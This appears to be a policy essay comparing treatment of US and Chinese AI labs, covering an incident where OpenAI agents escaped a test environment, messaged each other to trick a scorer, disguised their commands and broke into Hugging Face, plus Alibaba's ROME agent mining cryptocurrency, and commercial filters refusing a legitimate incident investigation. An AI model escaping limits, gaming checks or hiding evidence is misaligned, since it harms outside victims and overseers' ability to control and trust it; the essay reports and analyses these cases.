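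Kimi K3 is the obvious Chinese comparison. CAISI knew by 23 July that K3's safeguards hadn't prevented attempts at cyberattacks, and four days later anyone could download the weights. Moonshot got bad publicity, while Anthropic, whose safeguards were probably much stronger, lost 18 days of sales. K3's lower ability justifies some of the difference in treatment, since it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models managed six or seven. But its weak safeguards and irrevocable release were reasons to treat it more strictly. The larger reason for the difference is that the US government had no practical way to stop Moonshot. It can keep a Chinese model off its own devices, as some agencies did with DeepSeek's app, and it can publish a critical report, but it can't make a company in China withhold a model's weights.

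## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while CAISI was testing how well Kimi K3 could hack, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts open-weight models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. They got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

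Hugging Face then investigated using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, because filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work. US policymakers were debating limits on Chinese open-weight models at the time, so commentators in the US and China soon drew comparisons.

### Ten days from break-in to admission

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish, but the company did not know whose agents they were. The intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

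Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and others on a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse to carry out cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do. On 26 August it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which described the earlier events.

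| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage in an internal OpenAI system, and the company opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, and agents in the hacking test start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
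| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

In its July statement, OpenAI correctly wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously OpenAI monitored its tests and cited a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the hacking for a week.

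The earlier warnings are more damaging. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen signs of it in May. If so, OpenAI did not knowingly let its agents loose. But it restarted a hacking test, with reduced safeguards, before it understood what its agents had just done to its own systems.

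### What the outside investigators found

A second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the evaluation group, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

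OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

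Some agents also worked on hiding the evidence. In more than 7% of the records, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. The investigators saw only easily noticed trial runs of this trick and rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI's excerpts show that at least some of the agents could recognize the limits on what they were allowed to do, and that this did not reliably stop them. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of its task, but still gave weight to its goal of finding a solution. Another paused over the same problem until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. This is more troubling than the account in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which said that none of the agents considered what they were doing unethical.

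METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the two had agreed on a narrow scope. The investigators examined the agents' behavior, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of whether the company was careless.

### Pressure on OpenAI

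Many of OpenAI's first critics objected to its tone. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*. Executives at other AI companies wanted more details, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

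Others wanted new rules. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack. He thought companies would slow down only if they were liable for the harm they cause. In Tech Policy Press, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked Congress to hold hearings and consider making incident reports mandatory.

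The most serious accusation came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he opened an investigation on 9 September and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless". He sent 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's assessment did not determine when OpenAI found out.

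OpenAI's own timeline partly supports Hawley, because some staff had seen the behavior in May and the company resumed testing in July. It does not show that the people who resumed the tests knew what those staff had seen. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they mark in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That answers part of his complaint, but their conclusions did not cover everything he wants to know.

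Democrats also pressed OpenAI. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

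OpenAI imposed the most immediate restrictions on itself. It locked away the unreleased model and delayed its largest training runs. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI tightened its rules in part because of the breach, but also because it was preparing to release a more capable model, Astra. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models.

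Some official action that autumn had causes other than the breach. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covered several leading labs and had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. An Australian parliamentary hearing concerned a separate intrusion. On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, which was also the main weakness of the promises the labs made in 2023 and at Seoul.

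GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market throughout, although the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June over a reported jailbreak. One reason for the difference is that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity and was running without its usual safeguards. Another is that the public never had access to the main model. Still, the government acted faster and more forcefully over a disputed demonstration than over a real break-in. Both companies are American, so national bias cannot explain the difference.

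Other labs had this problem too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's admission, so without the Hugging Face breach the public might have learned of these cases later, or not at all. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September, and Meta and Google have acknowledged similar incidents. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* lists Anthropic's post and a letter to OpenAI from state attorneys general as further reading.

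### What GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its log of more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, which it did not name. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one planning an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, where the model had no such filter, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

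Many writers gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than this. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had used it "to detect the attack". TechRadar wrote in the headline of *In a twist of irony* that GLM-5.2 had contained the rogue OpenAI model. Michael Aaron Cody wrote in Foreign Policy In Focus that the attack was American and "the usable defense came from China". Hugging Face encouraged this reading. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that GLM-5.2 had helped the company contain the attack very quickly. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) quotes Delangue as saying, "We defended ourselves with an open model."

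The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, saw no evidence that open models had provided any significant defense during the attack. ChinaTalk concluded that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards. This fits the company's first account, which mentions GLM-5.2 only as a tool for analyzing the log. Hugging Face did use AI to detect the attack, but it did not say which model. Delangue also had a business reason to give an open model the credit, since Hugging Face makes its money by hosting open models.

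The correction matters to the policy argument. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argued that a ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending its own networks. If GLM-5.2 mainly analyzed the log, a ban would more likely have delayed Hugging Face's investigation by days. That delay would still matter, because a company can't tell which credentials to replace until it knows which ones an intruder has taken. Sherman's broader advice, to judge a model by what it can do in a particular situation and not by its country of origin, does not depend on the exaggerated claim.

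Cody blamed the American models' refusals on Washington's June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. He may be partly right, since Fable 5 had returned with tighter safeguards two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. But nobody has shown that Fable 5 was among the models Hugging Face tried, and the labs had their own reasons to block hacking requests. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI has since added the company to a program that gives trusted defenders more access.

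GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it would work on exploits, as CAISI had found in its tests. Someone who runs the model privately can use it to study an attack or plan one. Marcus thought the net effect of such models was hard to assess.

### The debate in Washington

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, discussed the incident with Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026). Webster said that some tasks required a near-frontier model that people could run without its maker's permission or observation, and that no American lab was offering one. He argued that China was ahead in that respect.

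Webster reviewed the legal tools Washington might use against Chinese models and found that most would not affect downloaded copies. The government could ban transactions with companies that host the models, remove the models from app stores or impose sanctions on their makers. Businesses might then avoid the models, but Webster thought he could probably still run one in his garage.

Webster also separated two arguments for a crackdown. The first is that any open-weight model becomes too dangerous to release once it is capable enough. He called this position principled, although it also suits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lose business to cheaper open models. The second is that the United States should ban only Chinese open-weight models, which he considered an openly competitive argument. His distinction is useful, but he dismissed the second argument too quickly. A government could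 worry about hidden flaws in a rival country's models, and Sherman accepts that this risk is real even though he opposes sorting models by nationality.

Nguyen was less impressed by the benefits of open models for defenders. He said criminals can adopt a new model faster because they need only one way in, while a company has to protect everything it runs.

Some American companies responded by trying to build alternatives. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open security tools. The newsletter Platformer attributed the alliance to frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to use models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had turned to Chinese ones.

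### How Chinese media told the story

ChinaTalk found a mixture of national pride and sober technical reporting in China. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that Z.ai's model had "saved the day". State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had sought help from a Chinese one. Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defense.

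This coverage was selective. The American models had failed because their filters blocked the material, which is weak evidence of how skilled they are. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had far outscored GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test of building exploits. The phrase "saved the day" also wrongly suggests that the model stopped the attack, but American outlets made the same mistake, so it is not good evidence of propaganda. ChinaTalk doubted that Beijing had ordered the patriotic angle, because Chinese outlets know that nationalist stories attract readers.

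*Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper published by China's science ministry, was more restrained. On 29 August it reported on the case, drawing on both American investigations, and asked how companies could detect such behavior in time. In a separate article, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry advised companies to treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, worried most about the agents' persistence. He wrote that an agent needs to succeed only once and can keep trying through ten thousand failures, whereas a human hacker gives up after hundreds.

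These writers treated the breach as a warning for Chinese companies too, which suggests that Chinese commentators did not see it only as an American failure.

### If the agents had been Chinese

Nobody seems to have asked publicly how Americans would have reacted if a Chinese lab had lost control of its agents in this way. Nguyen came closest when he imagined Americans responding with alarm about Chinese models targeting US citizens, because he expected criminals to use an open model such as Kimi K3 to attack both Americans and Chinese. But in his example, strangers misuse a model after its developer has released it, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself.

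In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), American experts warned that easily jailbroken open models, especially Chinese ones, would be able to carry out a similar attack within months. The warning is reasonable, because the safeguards on Chinese open models have been weak. It also shows how quickly discussion of an American lab's mistake can shift to Chinese labs that had nothing to do with it. In August, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) complained that some American politicians found it easier to cast China as a malign actor than to face a strong competitor.

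The reaction to DeepSeek suggests that a Chinese lab would have fared worse. Governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks, even though there had been no break-in. If a Chinese lab's agents had broken into Hugging Face, many officials would probably have suspected espionage. That suspicion would have had some basis, because Chinese companies are legally required to help the intelligence services. OpenAI could counter the suspicion that someone had ordered the attack by letting outsiders read its agents' reasoning. If a Chinese lab gave investigators the same access and officials still treated the break-in as a state attack, that would be strong evidence of a double standard.

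The response would also have depended on the tools available to officials. Hawley can demand documents from OpenAI's chief executive, but he has no such power over a company in Beijing. Officials might have gone straight to sanctions against a Chinese lab partly because they had no milder way to get answers.

For five days, between the two companies' disclosures, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it. A researcher could collect the guesses people made in that time, count how many blamed China, and check whether the same people changed their tone once they knew it was OpenAI. Fortune's article of 20 July is only one source, but it doesn't suggest a rush to blame China. It reported that the Chinese model's help had drawn even more attention than the attack.

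None of this coverage mentions a comparable disclosure by a Chinese lab. Chinese agents may have caused fewer incidents because they were less capable, as the July tests of Kimi K3 suggest. But a lab that runs fewer tests, monitors them less closely or keeps quiet about the results would also have no incidents on record. OpenAI's openness gave its critics much of their material, and Hawley built his case largely on an investigation the company had allowed.

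OpenAI should not get too much credit for coming forward, because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police. The incentive to stay silent is stronger when no victim has noticed. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Zhou also wanted stricter disclosure, and wanted confirmed facts kept separate from speculation. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. If that period starts when the developer learns of the incident, OpenAI would have met the deadline in July, even though it came forward a week after its agents' intrusion had ended.

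## Comparisons of all labs on the same measures

London campaigners protested against Google because DeepMind was nearby, and CAISI chose which American models to compare with DeepSeek's. In both cases, the scrutiny depended partly on which labs someone chose to examine. Two public indexes reduce this problem by scoring many labs on the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen on how much they disclose.

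### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on each company from model cards, research papers, news reports, public benchmarks and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

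Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American school scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each graded only the domains they knew well and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Country | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
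| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Small gaps in this table mean little. If all seven experts grade a domain, one expert who raises a company's grade there by a full letter raises its overall score by about 0.02. One such change could put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, but it would take about ten to put xAI ahead of Alibaba.

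The index also misses most of the events of the summer of 2026, because the institute stopped collecting evidence before Fable 5 and Kimi K3 launched and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Moonshot is not among the nine companies in the index.

### "Chinese labs are reckless" and "the West is no better"

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, which is above xAI and Mistral and below the other four American labs. The five American labs average 1.78, about one point higher than the Chinese companies. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice that, so knowing that a lab is American is little help in predicting its score.

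These scores partly support the claim that Chinese labs are reckless. None of the three Chinese labs scored close to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and all three got an F for risk assessment. But xAI and Mistral scored lower than Z.ai, so anyone who calls Z.ai reckless on this evidence has to say the same of them.

The claim that Western labs are no better than Chinese ones is wrong about the three leading American labs but right about xAI and Mistral. The institute comes close to making this claim when it calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one" and points out that one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. This even split is partly luck, because xAI, the American company that failed, missed a passing D- by 0.05 points.

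The ranking also changes quickly. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI scored higher than all three Chinese companies. Seven months later, it scored lower than two of them. The scandal over Grok's sexualized images can explain little of that fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms. Its grades dropped in the other domains where they could still fall, and for the first time since the index began, it didn't answer the survey.

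The Chinese average fell too, from 1.04 to 0.74, and DeepSeek's score fell by more than half. Some of these changes may be due to the index itself, since the institute added two indicators, and two members left the panel and one joined.

### The same F for the same omission

Risk assessment is the domain most relevant to the complaint about missing safety reports. The experts looked at whether each company had tested its best model for dangerous abilities and published the results. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all got an F, having reported no tests for biological or chemical weapons abilities on the models under review. xAI got a D- because its model card for Grok 4.1 gave some results but left large gaps.

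One panel that assessed all these labs together gave a French company and three Chinese companies the same grade for the same omission, as a critic with no double standard would. This makes the public silence about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look more like inattention than a considered view that Chinese labs have no obligation to publish a report.

Z.ai and Mistral are an even closer match. Both release the weights of their best models, and both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025. Neither had done so by June 2026. The panel gave Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F for safety frameworks. If nationality influenced those grades at all, it helped the Chinese company, but the experts said they graded Z.ai higher because it has a dedicated safety team.

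SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks, supplied the list of questions in this domain. It also shared its evidence with the institute, whose own panel did the grading. A low grade here and a low rating from SaferAI would therefore not be independent findings.

### Current harms

The national gap almost disappears in the current harms domain, which covers results instead of plans. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, Meta and DeepSeek each got a D-, and xAI got an F. Converted back into points, the grades average about 1.4 for the Chinese companies and about 1.5 for the American ones.

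Much of the evidence in this domain comes from public benchmarks. The table gives four of them. Meta's model had no scores.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
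| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful behavior, including resistance to jailbreaks and social bias. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies. A Chinese model came first on both. TrustLLM covers broader qualities, such as truthfulness and privacy, and the Center for AI Safety's collection includes tests of whether models lie under pressure or help with dangerous virology.

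Some of these averages are less comparable than they look:

- Gemini's 0.87 on HELM Safety matches the average of only four of its five tests. It leaves out a score of zero for social bias, which may reflect a technical fault. With the zero included, Gemini would get 0.70, below DeepSeek. Mistral's very low 0.14 on the same test counts in full.
- Gemini's 0.77 on AIR-Bench can't be right as an average, because it is lower than all four of the scores listed beneath it.
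- Alibaba has no result for one of the six tests in the last column, which measures how well AI agents resist attacks. If it had done as well there as Z.ai, its average would be 59.6, behind Gemini's.

The missing agent test matters because the labs' scores on it differ widely. DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral each scored about 90, where lower is better, while Z.ai scored 76, Gemini 68, Anthropic's Claude 44.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.5. OpenAI and Anthropic did far better than all the other labs, including the American ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek only with models from these two companies.

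The scores are even further apart on the virology test, though the labs rank in a different order. The table treats lower scores as better, so they must show how often a model answered hazardous questions. Gemini answered 99.5% of them, the same as Alibaba's model, and DeepSeek's model answered all of them. Claude answered 42%, Grok 44% and GPT-5.5 84%.

### Incidents in American and Chinese records

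The other main evidence on current harms is a list of incidents. Meta had no benchmark scores, so its D- is probably based largely on this list, which includes a $375 million jury verdict in New Mexico over child safety on Meta's platforms. For OpenAI and Google, the list includes lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for a relative's death.

The entries for Chinese labs are milder. Researchers found a DeepSeek database of more than a million records, including users' chats, that was open to anyone on the internet. A Chinese government center listed Z.ai's chatbot among apps that collected more personal data than users had agreed to.

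Alibaba's entry resembles OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face. During training, an Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught this activity, rather than the researchers training the agent. The institute doesn't describe any break-in at another company, so the harm was smaller than at Hugging Face. Alibaba disclosed the episode in a research paper, and some of the institute's experts credited the company with handling it properly.

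We think this list probably makes the Chinese companies look safer than they are. American plaintiffs can sue and force companies to hand over internal documents, which journalists then report on. A researcher in the United States might find much less about a similar death linked to a Chinese chatbot. American chatbots may also have caused more harm, but the index can't distinguish greater harm from better records.

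### Does the index favor Western habits?

Several indicators are easier for a Western company to meet. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators depend on whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme or endorsed a statement. One of these concerns a reporting process run by the G7, to which China does not belong, and another concerns the institute's own survey. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, where companies score best if they publish a detailed policy.

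Chinese firms also report some of their testing to regulators in private, so the experts can't see those results or give credit for them. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor safety work, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

Answering the survey seems to have had a limited effect on companies' scores. The five companies that answered were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't answer, though it might have scored lower without its answers.

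Chinese firms do better on some indicators. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, so all three Chinese firms met the standard for watermarking. The Future of Life Institute found no text watermarks from Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. In the December 2025 edition, it reported that its experts had praised Chinese rules on labeling and incident reporting, which they thought gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

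The institute also explains Chinese regulation to its experts so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American assumptions. The explanation covers binding laws, local rules, technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. The institute notes that standards described as voluntary can be compulsory in practice, because regulators use them to decide whether a company has obeyed the law. It does not settle whether an American company's voluntary promise is a better guide to that company's conduct than a Chinese draft rule is to a Chinese company's.

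This background is relevant to labeling and privacy, but it does little to explain the three F grades in risk assessment. The institute itself says China has no binding national rule that requires companies to assess the most extreme risks. A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, but it specifies tests only for cyberattacks. A Shenzhen regulation requires some assessment of high-risk uses but doesn't apply to these three companies. The companies therefore had no legal duty to assess extreme risks that the experts could have credited. The background also doesn't show whether the companies ran such tests voluntarily.

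The institute's written advice gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, including the criticism that relying on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". Mistral and each American company get advice about their own conduct. In the shared text, the institute says each company lacks a whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents", but elsewhere it reports that experts criticized Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

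This clearly treats the companies as a national group. It may just be a drafting shortcut, and the grades do distinguish between the three firms. But Z.ai answered a long survey and got the same advice as DeepSeek, which didn't answer it, so the institute gave Z.ai little reason to answer again.

### What labs disclose

Wan and colleagues measured transparency in general, of which safety is only one part. They scored each company on 100 items, such as the size of its training data, its tests for risks, and how it enforces its usage rules, and gave one point for each item it disclosed. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores, and doing so gained them almost ten points on average.

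The scores date from December 2025 and cover older models, including DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. The table shows the companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index. Aigazine, a website about AI, lists the totals for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are consistent with the group average that Wan and colleagues report.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Items on risk disclosed | Basic facts about the model disclosed |
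|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 25% |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 75% |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | 75% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The five American companies in the table average 33 and the two Chinese ones 29, so the national gap is small. DeepSeek is close behind OpenAI in this table but came second to last in the AI Safety Index. The two results are compatible because DeepSeek earned many of its points by explaining how it built R1, as Stoyanovich told Congress, while the institute's experts looked for safety policies that DeepSeek doesn't have. A critic can therefore make DeepSeek look average or terrible by choosing which index to cite.

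The column on risk is more relevant to safety reports. It covers five items, including whether the company tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three points out of five. DeepSeek, Google and Meta each earned one, and Alibaba, xAI and Mistral earned none. As with the agent test, the gap is between two American labs and the rest, which include both Western and Chinese companies.

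Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that American companies score higher on average but also hold the two lowest scores. This comparison is weak evidence about Chinese companies, because the four foreign companies include one from Israel and one from France.

Seven companies wrote their own reports, which let them reveal things they had never published. The researchers had to compile the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese firms with scores, and a Chinese-speaking team member read the documents that were not in English. Not writing their own reports may have lowered the two firms' totals, but the researchers also compiled Anthropic's report, and Anthropic got the highest total. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did not reply to the researchers and has no score.

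Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The researchers had made the test harder, which explains some of the drop, but IBM and Writer improved under the same rules. These results don't fit a pattern of Western companies steadily opening up while Chinese ones stayed closed.

### Changing only the nationality

Both indexes measure what labs do, so they can't show whether the public or the press judges the same conduct more harshly when the lab is Chinese. A survey experiment can test this directly. The researcher writes one account of a lab that releases a model without a safety report, tells a random half of participants that the lab is in San Francisco and the other half that it is in Hangzhou, and asks everyone whether the release was reckless.

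The experiment needs a fairly large sample. Suppose half the participants would call the American lab reckless and 60% would say the same of the Chinese one. The researcher would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a clear difference between the groups might not reflect prejudice, since people told that a lab is Chinese may reasonably worry that its government can read users' messages. The account should therefore rule out such concerns for both groups, for example by saying that customers run the model on their own computers. Participants should also answer a question to which the lab's location is irrelevant, such as whether the lab should have published its test results before release. If the answers still differ, prejudice is a much more likely explanation.

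Press coverage is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign nationalities to the companies in news stories. They can instead find companies that did nearly the same thing and compare how many articles criticized each one. Z.ai and Mistral would be a good pair, since both promised a safety framework at Seoul and neither had published one two years later. Researchers would have to account for how much attention each company normally gets, and should ideally use newspapers from outside France and China. To judge how harsh the articles are, readers could rate them with the companies' names and countries removed.

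## Reasons offered for treating labs differently

Two labs can do nearly the same thing and still deserve different treatment. Critics, companies and governments have offered several reasons for treating labs differently. A critic who sincerely relies on one of these reasons will apply it to every lab it fits, regardless of country, so we can compare the treatment we would expect under each reason with how labs were actually treated.

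| Reason | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The lab broke a promise | Signatories that fell short, such as xAI and Z.ai, get the same criticism |
| The model is more capable | The leading American labs face the most pressure |
| Nobody can recall open weights | Meta and Mistral draw the same charge as DeepSeek |
| Chinese law can compel a firm to hand over data | Bans cover all apps that store data in China, but not weights that run elsewhere |
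| The lab answers to a regulator at home | Critics ask less of it, but only on risks that the regulator covers |
| The lab might listen | Critics press labs that have responded before |

### Broken promises

One reason for treating labs differently is that only some of them made promises, and breaking a promise is itself a wrong. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind made this argument. It also helps explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, received fewer complaints about missing reports.

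This reason is weaker among the companies that signed the Seoul text, which requires them to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories are on the list, including xAI. The other six signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. All six did worse than xAI on this promise, yet we know of no protest or open letter about any of them. They come from five countries, so nationality is a poor explanation for the silence. A better explanation is that most of them get less attention.

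Critics attacked xAI, but not Z.ai, over missing safety results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) treated the two alike, crediting both with sharing more about how they assess risks. It also said that companies' disclosures still fell short.

Labs also change their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's later finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. A critic who judges labs only by their promises would have to expect less of these companies just as their models become more powerful.

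### Capability

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards keep people from misusing it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They can no longer rely on a lack of dangerous abilities for those models, so they have to show that their filters block dangerous answers and that thieves cannot copy the weights.

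There is good reason to be stricter with the leading labs. If one of their models has no safety report, outsiders don't know whether the safeguards that everyone depends on work, whereas a missing report on a weak model leaves them unsure whether it has any dangerous abilities.

The prediction held in the summer of 2026, when the models the US government restricted were Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. It also fits the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fits DeepSeek R1 less well, because R1 was no more capable than OpenAI's o1 but drew far more alarm, including about its safeguards.

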